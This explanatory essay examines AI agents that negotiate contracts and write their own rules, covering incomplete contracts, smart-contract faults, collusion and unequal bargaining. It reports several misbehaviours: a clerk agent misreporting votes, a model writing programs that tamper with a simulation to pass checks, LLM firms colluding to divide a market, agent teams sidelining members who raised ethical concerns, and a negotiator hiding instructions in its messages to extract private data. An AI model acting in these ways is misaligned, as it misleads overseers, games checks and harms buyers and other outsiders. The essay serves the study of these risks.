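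*AgentCity* (2026) proposes a test that no one has yet run, in which some of the legislators are hostile language-model agents. Of its 200 agents, 30 (15 percent) would be adversarial from the start. A proposal needs five sponsors, which the adversaries could easily supply themselves. Agents then rank all the proposals, and the one that beats the most rivals in head-to-head comparisons wins. Software flags agents whose rankings are suspiciously similar. This may catch crude collusion, but honest agents running on the same model might also rank proposals similarly.

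The plan also depends on being able to trust the "clerk" agents that run the debates, check proposals and turn them into code. In *Can AI agents make law?*, the supposedly neutral secretary favoured whoever had spoken first and misreported some of the votes without being told to.

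## Incomplete terms and faulty code

A contract can also fail when both agents keep to its terms. Suppose A sells B a data file, and the software that enforces their contract can check whether a file has arrived but not whether it is good. A carefully prepared file costs A 1 unit and is worth 4 to B. A carelessly prepared one costs A nothing and is worth 1 to B. Under the contract, B pays A a price p on delivery.

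| | A earns | B earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful file | p − 1 | 4 − p | 3 |
| Careless file | p | 1 − p | 1 |

Whatever the price, A earns 1 more by being careless. A fine doesn't help, because the software must charge it for both kinds of file or neither. B expects a careless file and will pay at most 1, so the traders miss out on 2 of the 3 units they could have gained.

A contract can be incomplete because no court could verify an important term, because the term would cost too much to draft or enforce, or because nobody can describe every relevant event in advance. Sometimes the parties leave a term vague on purpose to keep some discretion.

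### A loss that no rule removes

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, prove that incomplete terms can cause a loss under any rule, whether it uses fines, bonuses, recommendations or limits on what agents may do. Their model lists possible situations, each with a known probability. The contract's language sorts these situations into groups, and a rule must treat all the situations in a group alike. They call a group incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in every situation in it.

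For example, suppose the software can read the date of A's file but can't tell whether the market has moved since then. Refreshing the data costs A 1 unit. The refresh is worth 2 units to B if the market has moved and nothing if it hasn't. A contract that always requires a refresh wastes 1 unit when the market hasn't moved, and one that never requires it gives up a net gain of 1 unit when the market has.

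But an incontractible group doesn't always cause a loss. If B can see whether the market has moved, the contract can let B order a refresh for 1.5, and B will do so only when it is worthwhile. Huang and colleagues therefore need the stronger assumption that, under every available rule, there is a positive probability of a situation in which no outcome with the largest total payoff is a Nash equilibrium among selfish agents.

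The proof is then short. For a rule M and a situation ω, let W\*(ω) be the largest possible total payoff and W_M(ω) the largest total in any equilibrium. The loss from using rule M is

Δ(M) = the average of W\*(ω) − W_M(ω) over all situations, weighted by their probabilities.

This difference is never negative, because no equilibrium's total can exceed the largest possible total. By assumption, it is positive in some situations that can occur, so its average is positive too. The average loss also has a minimum size. For example, if the least likely situation has a probability of 0.1, and missing the best outcome always lowers the total by at least 1 unit, the average loss is at least 0.1 under every rule.

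The assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the theorem is only useful if we know when the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues give two sufficient conditions for games in which a player is always better off defecting. One is that some defection leaves the same verifiable record as doing one's part. Any payment is then the same in both cases, so it can't affect the choice, just as the price didn't affect A's choice of file. The other is that the largest possible penalty is smaller than the gain from defecting. They acknowledge that the assumption fails when contracts can cover everything, or when penalties have no limit and depend on the right facts.

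Economists have disputed how much incompleteness matters. As Huang and colleagues recount, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that parties can do just as well with a contract written in terms of payoffs, even if they can't describe the events behind them. B's right to order a refresh works similarly, since the contract never mentions the market. The argument holds only if the parties can foresee their possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate, and other economists have questioned whether real parties could meet these conditions. The file of unknown quality is a harder case, because if B could avoid paying by calling a file careless, it would always have a reason to do so.

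### Agents that value the total

Huang and colleagues propose changing the agents as well as the rules. A prosocial agent, in their terminology, maximises

uᵢ + λW,

where uᵢ is its own payoff, W is the total payoff and λ is the weight it gives to the total. A careless file gains A 1 unit and reduces the total by 2, so A prepares a careful one if λ is above one half. Huang and colleagues prove that a large enough λ makes the best outcome an equilibrium, provided the agents themselves know enough to identify it. They also prove that λ never destroys an efficient equilibrium that selfish agents already had.

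To test this, they took prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts and gave each agent a second choice, between high and low effort, which no contract could observe. Applying their formula to the two traders' original payoffs, and multiplying by 12 to avoid fractions, gives the following game once a contract has made both cooperate:

| | B works hard | B slacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A works hard** | 22, 22 | 19, 24 |
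| **A slacks** | 24, 19 | 18, 18 |

Without a contract, the traders would defect and get 10 each. With a contract, each gains 2 by slacking while the other works hard, so the best outcome is not an equilibrium. But if one slacks, the other does better by working hard, and together they get 43 out of a possible 44. The theorem guarantees a loss that no contract can remove, but here it is only about 2 percent, compared with two thirds in the sale of the file.

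The researchers ran 30 scenarios of each type five times with each of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's, and gave the rest neither instruction. Agents could negotiate either an unenforced agreement or one that the software enforced after a separate coding model turned it into a program. The figures show how often pairs reached the largest total payoff, averaged over the models.

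| | Told to be selfish | No instruction | Told to be prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, no contract | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |
| Stag hunt, no contract | 15.1% | 28.1% | 100.0% |
| Stag hunt, unenforced | 16.7% | 94.4% | 99.5% |
| Stag hunt, enforced | 32.1% | 82.4% | 97.7% |

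Selfish agents with an enforced contract usually cooperated on the action it covered (82 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 98 percent in the stag hunt), but they often skimped on hidden effort. In versions without hidden effort, their shortfall from the best outcome fell from 60 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and 68 in the stag hunt to 16 in both. This supports the explanation that agents defect on whatever the contract doesn't cover.

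These percentages overstate the loss, because a pair with one slacker counts as a complete failure. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63 percent of the payoff that prosocial agents earned without a contract, and in the stag hunt they earned 87 percent.

Huang and colleagues conclude that deployed agents need explicit training or instruction to be prosocial. They estimated λ from how uninstructed models played without a contract or hidden effort, and found it was close to zero for every model except GPT-4o. Yet the middle column suggests that the same models needed only an unenforced agreement to reach the best outcome about nine times in ten. The wording may have helped, since a sample prompt in the paper tells agents to honour their commitment. Perhaps training could have the more modest aim of getting agents to keep their promises, without also getting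 them to value everyone's welfare.

The researchers also ran 900 games in GovSim's fishery, where the agents voted on a rule each month. Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons, against a sustainable maximum of 600, and kept the fishery going about four months longer. Unenforced agreements added about 30 tons. Enforced contracts reduced the catch by about 28 tons when the fish reproduced at a fixed rate.

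The theorem can't explain that last result, because a nearly ideal rule of 10 tons per agent each month was easy to write. Instead, agents set limits far too low and kept emergency limits after the danger had passed. They renegotiated in only 12.2 percent of the rounds in which their contract was provably inefficient.

Selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones. In the traders' original game, a fully prosocial A cooperates even if it knows that B will defect, because their combined payoff is then 3 instead of 2. A gets nothing and B gets 3. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that a single selfish agent can cause a group to collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect one another's source code for prosociality before working together.

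They didn't test this answer, and it would be hard to put into practice. Prosociality in their experiments was a short instruction in the prompt, which another instruction could override. Training it into the model would make it harder to remove but also harder to inspect. B would also need proof that the agent it inspected was the agent it was dealing with, a problem that also arises when programs read each other's code. Until someone solves this, a prosocial agent needs contracts to protect it against open cheating.

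### When code departs from what people meant

Turning an agreement into code can introduce errors. In one fishery contract that Huang and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4o agents had agreed that anyone exceeding the limit would forfeit their catch for the next two months. The coding model wrote a counter that starts at 2 when an agent exceeds the limit and falls by 1 at the end of every month, including the month of the offence, so the penalty lasts only one month. The researchers thought that models translated such clauses well, but they didn't measure this.

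Agents who read only the agreement would expect the longer ban, but the software enforces the shorter one. Such a difference can be disastrous when more is at stake. *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (Do, Sohrabi and Ul Hassan, 2026) cites the 2016 attack on The DAO as a well-known example. The DAO was an investment fund built on a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money. Its members had put in about $150 million worth of ether, the Ethereum blockchain's currency, and voted on how to invest it.

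Members who disagreed with the majority could split off and take their share with them. Each member was clearly meant to do this only once, but the code paid the departing member before setting that member's balance to zero. The attacker's account was itself a program, which responded to the payment by requesting another split. Because the code still showed the full balance, it moved the same share again. By repeating this, the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

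The DAO's published terms gave the code priority over any explanation of it. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that this made the withdrawals legitimate. Most of the Ethereum community disagreed. The code locked the withdrawn ether for several weeks, which gave developers time to change Ethereum's own software. In July 2016, most of the people running the network adopted a version that moved the ether to a new contract, where members could reclaim it. A minority rejected the change and continued the old blockchain, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's withdrawals were never reversed.

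The attacker had followed the code of the members' rule exactly, and it took people outside the contract to decide that the members' intention mattered more.

### Can agents find and repair the faults?

If agents could reliably find such faults, they could check one another's contracts before signing. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 541 past attacks on blockchain contracts, using copies of the blockchains as they were before each attack. The best configurations scored 37.5 percent at detecting the fault and 23.4 percent at repairing it. When exploiting the fault, the best configuration obtained an average of 43.7 percent of the original attacker's profit.

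These scores don't prove that attacking is easier than detecting, because agents in the exploitation and repair tasks were told what kind of fault the contract had and where it was. Repair was the hardest task even with that help, because a successful repair had to stop the attack and still let earlier legitimate transactions go through. The best agent stopped the attack in 47.9 percent of cases but met both conditions in only 23.4 percent. An agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9 percent of attacks, but almost all of its repairs also blocked legitimate use.

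EVMBench, released in February 2026 by OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec, produced more encouraging results. The agents tested on it detected up to 45.6 percent of 120 faults and exploited 72.2 percent of a selected subset. Its developers concluded that finding faults was the main obstacle. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) point out in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that nearly all of the audits behind these faults were public before the newer models came out, so those models may have seen the answers in training.

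They therefore collected 22 attacks that happened after every tested model's release. The best agent detected 65 percent of the faults, but all 110 attempts at a profitable attack failed. These agents got no hints, which may be one reason they did so much worse than the agents in *CyberChainBench*. The tests took place in late February and early March 2026, so they are a poor guide to newer models. The detection rates matter most for agents checking a contract before signing it, and on these figures a clean report would be weak evidence that the contract is safe.

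People wrote most of the contracts in these benchmarks, and contracts written by models may have different faults. Do and colleagues had three models write 1,033 smart contracts from short descriptions and scanned them with an automated tool. The tool found at least one weakness in 47.4 percent of GPT-4.1's contracts, 53.2 percent of Gemini 2.5's and more than 75 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Claude's contracts averaged 222 lines, compared with 33 for GPT-4.1's, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

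Those rates are only a rough guide. The researchers based their descriptions on contracts with known weaknesses, counted even low-severity warnings and didn't check whether anyone could exploit the faults. They also gave the models one attempt and no instructions about security. *Beyond Code Similarity* (2025) found that model-written contracts closely resembled real ones but, without extra context, often didn't do what they were supposed to do. Neither study had agents write contracts for their own dealings, where a selfish agent might also leave a fault in on purpose.

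### What the defences cost

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated requirement in every possible case. For The DAO, the requirement could have been that no member ever withdraws more than its balance. The proof covers only that requirement, and somebody has to think of it first. A fully verified contract would still pay A for a careless file. Do and colleagues similarly distinguish well-known coding errors, which verification can detect, from errors of logic, where the program works exactly as written but the design is wrong. Verification takes expert work, and agents would have to repeat it whenever they changed a rule.

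Simulating a rule before adopting it takes less work, since agents only have to run it and see what happens. But the simulation covers only the cases they try, as with the test runs in Rehm's fishery. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) shows that a deliberate cheat can pass such a test. Models wrote programs to play Cleanup, the game with the river and the apples, and each program had to pass an automatic code check and a 50-step trial.

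Gallego found no cheating in the ordinary runs. But when he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat, it wrote five programs that tampered with the simulation instead of playing the game. All five passed the check and the trial, and rewards rose as much as 59-fold. Measures of social welfare also improved, so agents judging proposals by those measures might have welcomed the programs. A longer trial wouldn't necessarily help, because trials need to include tests for tampering as well as for bad results.

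An expiry date limits how long a bad rule can do damage. It might have helped the groups in Niranjani and colleagues' study that kept contributing after contributions had begun to destroy value. It might also have helped the fishing agents of Huang and colleagues, whose old rule stayed in force until three of the five voted for a new one. With an expiry date, the excessive limits would have lapsed without a vote. But so would good ones, and agents that failed to agree on a replacement in time could have emptied the lake.

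Contracts that expire often must also be renegotiated often, which was a burden in the marketplace where every trade needed a new contract. Expiry can discourage investment too. If A spends 1 unit adapting its files to B's system, and the adapted files are useless to anyone else, B can wait for the contract to lapse and then offer a price that doesn't cover A's cost.

If the technology allows amendment, agents can correct a good rule's faults without discarding the rule. Of the 541 contracts in *CyberChainBench*, 388 had no mechanism for replacing their code. However, whoever controls such a mechanism can also install code that takes everyone's deposits. A vote or a waiting period reduces this risk, but it also delays repairs, which gives an attacker more time.

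The possibility of amendment can also weaken penalties. In the step-by-step scheme of Geffner and colleagues, the software destroys the money that a free-rider is fined. Once an agent has free-ridden, destroying the money helps nobody, so both agents would gain by amending the rule and sharing the money instead. An agent that expects this has less to fear from the fine. To prevent this, the agents would have to make the penalty impossible to amend, but then they couldn't fix it if it turned out to be faulty.

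Human override can deal with events that nobody foresaw, as it did for The DAO. The Ricardian contract, which inspired the enforced agreements of Huang and colleagues, is one way to prepare for an override. Its text in ordinary language is the binding agreement, the code implements that text as closely as possible, and a court settles disputes by reading the text. A fishing agent could then demand the two-month ban that its group had voted for. The parties would have to pay for the court and accept its judgment, which removes some of the certainty code was supposed to provide.

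People can also step in before a contract takes effect. Peng and colleagues recommend that agents scan for common faults while human auditors look for faults that depend on the contract's purpose. Each audit takes time and money, and agents that sign thousands of small contracts a day couldn't wait for an auditor to check each one. People can intervene afterwards only if the money can still be recovered. A platform could hold large payments for a few days, as The DAO's code happened to do, but honest traders would wait just as long for their money.

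## Weaker parties and outsiders

A rule can have complete terms and sound code, keep every member cooperating, and still be unfair to members who got poor terms or to people who never had a vote. The agents that gain from such a rule have no selfish reason to change it.

### Being represented by a weaker model

When only one agent can make offers, it can keep the whole gain from a deal, but when any agent can, the split depends on how well each one bargains.

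Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which bargaining skill affected what people paid for real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let its model, Claude, trade their belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, what prices they wanted, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 and negotiated in ordinary language, without checking back with the person it represented. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

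Anthropic ran four markets at the same time with the same people and goods, and didn't reveal until later which one was real. In the real market and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. This let the researchers compare how the same person did with each model.

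People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, once through Opus and once through Haiku, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Across all 782 sales in the four markets, an Opus seller got an estimated $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12, though Anthropic notes that they may be overestimates if Opus was also better at finding promising deals.

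The two effects nearly cancel when both sides use Opus. On these estimates, prices would be almost the same if everybody paid for the stronger model as if nobody did, and the upgrade helps most against people who haven't bought it.

Instructions had much less effect. Sellers who asked for an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once the researchers controlled for asking price, the difference was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for an aggressive agent didn't pay less.

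After trading ended, participants ranked their results from the four markets without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. They rated the fairness of individual deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides.

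Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The survey is too small to show that nobody noticed, since at least 20 of the 28 participants would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. But a customer in an ordinary market would probably find the disadvantage harder to notice, because they see only one outcome, while these participants could compare several side by side.

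Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their tastes, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would like. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports 201 participants. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless. The other half also had to try to ensure that everyone went home with a book.

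The researchers then replayed each trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents told to be ruthless scored 0.02 higher than agents told to be cooperative, while agents running on Opus scored 0.12 higher than agents running on Haiku, a difference six times as large.

These scores depend on Claude's estimate of what each person would like. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. But a strong agent can bargain well for a book that its owner doesn't want. The company found that missing information about people hurt the results more than poor trading did.

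The agents in both experiments bargained over terms but did not design the market's rules, so the evidence about agent-designed institutions is indirect. It still suggests that a person with a weaker agent could also end up with worse contracts or laws. A bad clause might be harder to notice than a bad price, especially if it applies only in rare situations.

Some agents also win by trickery. Clubic reports that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between agents in a competition at MIT. One of the most effective agents made its opponents reveal private information by hiding instructions in its messages. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report, says that warm, empathetic agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones, so a friendly manner does not guarantee a fair deal.

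According to Realtid, Anthropic's researchers suggest certifying agents, much as human brokers are licensed, and testing whether an agent has understood its client. Certification could keep incompetent agents out of a market, but Haiku might pass and still get less for the bike. Vaccaro warns that if the best agents go first to people who can afford them, existing inequalities in bargaining power could grow.

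### A contract between two sellers

Outsiders have even less protection because they can't refuse to sign. Suppose sellers A and B offer the same data file and can make copies at no cost. Each can charge 6 or 4. Four buyers value the file at 8 and a fifth values it at 5. Buyers choose the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices match.

If both sellers charge 6, four of the five buyers pay and each seller earns 12. If both charge 4, all five buy and each seller earns 10. A seller that charges 4 while the other charges 6 gets all five buyers and earns 20. Each seller therefore does better by charging 4, whatever the other does.

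Now suppose the sellers sign a contract under which a seller that undercuts the other pays it 11:

| | B charges 6 | B charges 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 6** | 12, 12 | 11, 9 |
| **A charges 4** | 9, 11 | 10, 10 |

The contract's payment now makes charging 6 the dominant strategy. The software that enforces the contract can't distinguish this payment from the traders' fine for cheating, because both depend on what two agents did.

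The buyers' combined gain (the value of the files to them minus what they pay) falls by 9, from 17 to 8, while the sellers gain 4. The fifth buyer gets no file. The contract is still a success by the standard of the single-proposer theorem, because it maximises the total for the agents in the game.

By Coase's reasoning, the buyers could pay the sellers something between 4 and 9 to keep the price at 4. But they would be paying for a price they would have had anyway if the sellers could not sign contracts. Each buyer would also prefer to let the others pay.

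Courts in most countries refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, so human cartels have to police their own members. A smart contract that holds the sellers' deposits would remove that difficulty.

### Sellers that collude without a contract

Language models can also collude without a contract. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outside rules could prevent this. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much to produce of two goods. The more they produced in total, the lower the price. The firms saw recent results but couldn't talk to each other.

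The market comes from an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which a good's price is 100 minus half the total quantity produced. One firm makes the first good for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. If each firm chooses the best quantities for itself, given what the other produces, both firms make both goods and each earns about 1,444 per round. If they divide the market and each makes only its cheaper good, each can earn 1,800.

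Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three arrangements:

- **No governance.** The firms simply tried to maximise profit.
- **A written prohibition.** Each firm's prompt contained a fixed text that forbade collusion and market division, with no penalties.
- **A governance graph.** This is a public file that lists the standings a firm can have, the evidence that changes its standing, and the penalties attached. A firm can go from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, and can return to good standing if its behaviour improves.

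In the third arrangement, one program looks for signs of market division in the public results. Another applies only the penalties listed in the file and records every step in a permanent log. The software never changes what a firm produces. As with the marketplace's regulator, the penalties are supposed to make the offence unprofitable.

If p is the chance that the system catches collusion, S the resulting loss to the firm and Δπ the extra profit per round, the researchers' condition for deterrence is

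pS ≥ Δπ.

Dividing the market brings each firm about 356 in extra profit per round. If the system has a 50% chance of catching the firms, the penalty must be at least about 711 per firm to deter collusion. If the firms collude for five rounds before anyone reacts, the penalty must outweigh five rounds of extra profit.

The researchers ran each arrangement 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matched and mixed pairs. They graded collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The average score fell from 3.1 without governance to 1.8 with the governance graph, and the share of severe cases fell from 50 percent to 5.6 percent. The written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion.

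This is good evidence that a prohibition in the prompt isn't enough for these models. The reason the governance graph worked is less clear. Firms under the graph faced fines, but they also received a notice every round about their standing and what the system was monitoring. Sending the same notices without fines would show how much the notices contributed.

The grades also depend only on how the firms divide production, not on prices. The researchers' definitions give some odd results when applied to Lin and colleagues' market. In the table, both firms follow the same pattern, with the cheaper good listed first.

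| Units each firm makes | Price | Profit per firm | Collusion grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 and 27 (each firm acts independently) | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 | 70 | 1,800 | 4 |
| 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 4 |
| 30 and 30 | 70 | 1,500 | 0 |

Lin and colleagues often saw a split of roughly 80 to 5. This split counts as severe collusion, although buyers would pay less than if the firms acted independently. Two firms that each made 30 units of each good would charge the full cartel price but get a grade of 0. A fall in the average grade shows that firms stopped dividing the market, but doesn't by itself show that buyers paid less. If a monitor looked only for market division, firms would also learn to collude by cutting output evenly.

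Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists collusion among the failures its researchers found in swarms of Claude agents. According to Clubic, several companies told the French competition authority that they feared collusion if agents negotiated prices with one another. METR's August 2026 account of the Hugging Face intrusion, which Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) summarises, shows that agents can also coordinate without anyone's permission.

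Outsiders can suffer even when agents are only dividing up their work. Infobae describes a study by Anthropic and the MATS research programme that compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 simulated business and software tasks. The teams did better commercially and worse ethically on every task. In one task, a bank wanted higher margins on new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending, while the team planned a campaign aimed at low-income areas. When agents raised ethical concerns, others ignored their messages or left them out of later conversations. The ethical gap was much smaller with Opus 4.5 than with two older models.

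### Limits that agents can't rewrite

Several researchers want humans to set outer limits and let agents write their own rules within them. The sellers' contract is a useful test of these proposals, because both parties want it and it works as intended.

*AgentCity* proposes a separation of powers in which agents write working rules as smart contracts, software carries them out, and humans settle disputes. Every agent has an identifiable human owner who answers for it. The agents' rules rest on foundational contracts that only humans can change, and a proposal that violates these contracts is supposed to fail a check before it takes effect.

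That check would stop the sellers only if humans had banned price fixing in the foundational contracts and the system classified a fine for undercutting as price fixing. Otherwise, somebody would have to notice the contract and bring it to the human judges. Publishing every contract makes this easier, but it also helps each seller see whether the other is cheating.

*AgentCity* assumes that if each agent serves its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the agents as a group will serve human interests. The sellers' agents do serve their owners, but the buyers lose as a result. The assumption holds here only if "reasonable" owners are willing to give up 2 each. The system also makes agents less flexible, since they can't change the standards humans judge them by, and it excludes agents without a known owner. Nobody has yet run the planned experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents, so there is no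 evidence that the separation works.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, is about the boundary between the human economy and a new layer of agent markets, which it calls a "sandbox economy". Baronchelli's *Who governs the swarm?* (2026) summarises the DeepMind paper's warning that the sandbox economy will emerge by accident and spill over into the human one. The alternative is to design the boundary deliberately and decide what may cross it.

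Whoever controls the way out of such a market, such as a platform or a payment company, would have to enforce the limit. The limit could contain a crash by stopping losses before they reached people's bank accounts. It would be less useful against the sellers, because buyers pay the higher price in an ordinary purchase, so the enforcer would have to inspect the terms behind each sale.

A tighter boundary also makes the market less useful. Three of Project Deal's four markets were harmless because nobody exchanged any goods, but that also meant nobody could use them to get something they wanted, such as a bike. Human review at the boundary might be a compromise. A reviewer could have caught the deal in the real market that got one employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, but would have had to read all 186 deals.

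The DeepMind researchers also discuss giving every user's agent the same starting budget, which would help people with less money. In Project Deal, every agent had $100 and people whose agents used Opus still did better, which suggests that equal budgets aren't enough to make bargaining equal.

Tewolde proposes mechanism cards, based on the documents in which AI companies describe a model's uses and limitations. A card for a contracting system, for example, would list the infrastructure the system needs, its theoretical guarantees, the version researchers tested, how well that version performed, and any safety failures they observed. Tewolde also wants evaluators to ask who benefits from cooperation and who bears the burdens.

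A platform could ignore a card unless a regulator or customer insisted on it. A card would leave agents free to write whatever rules they like, but its warnings would cover only failures that somebody had tested for. A card based on *CoopEval* could include the finding that contracts produced the most cooperation, but nothing about buyers, because the games had none. Cards are also better suited to describing the procedure for writing rules than the individual rules, since agents may write a new contract for every sale.

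A platform could combine these measures by publishing every contract, testing how each type affects prices, and fining sellers that fix prices. This would still not cover agreements that span more than one platform. Baronchelli expects a few companies to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them, and asks whether a person harmed by the result could reach someone with the authority to put it right. The fifth buyer in the example would first have to find out that the contract existed, and would then need a complaints process open to people who never signed it.
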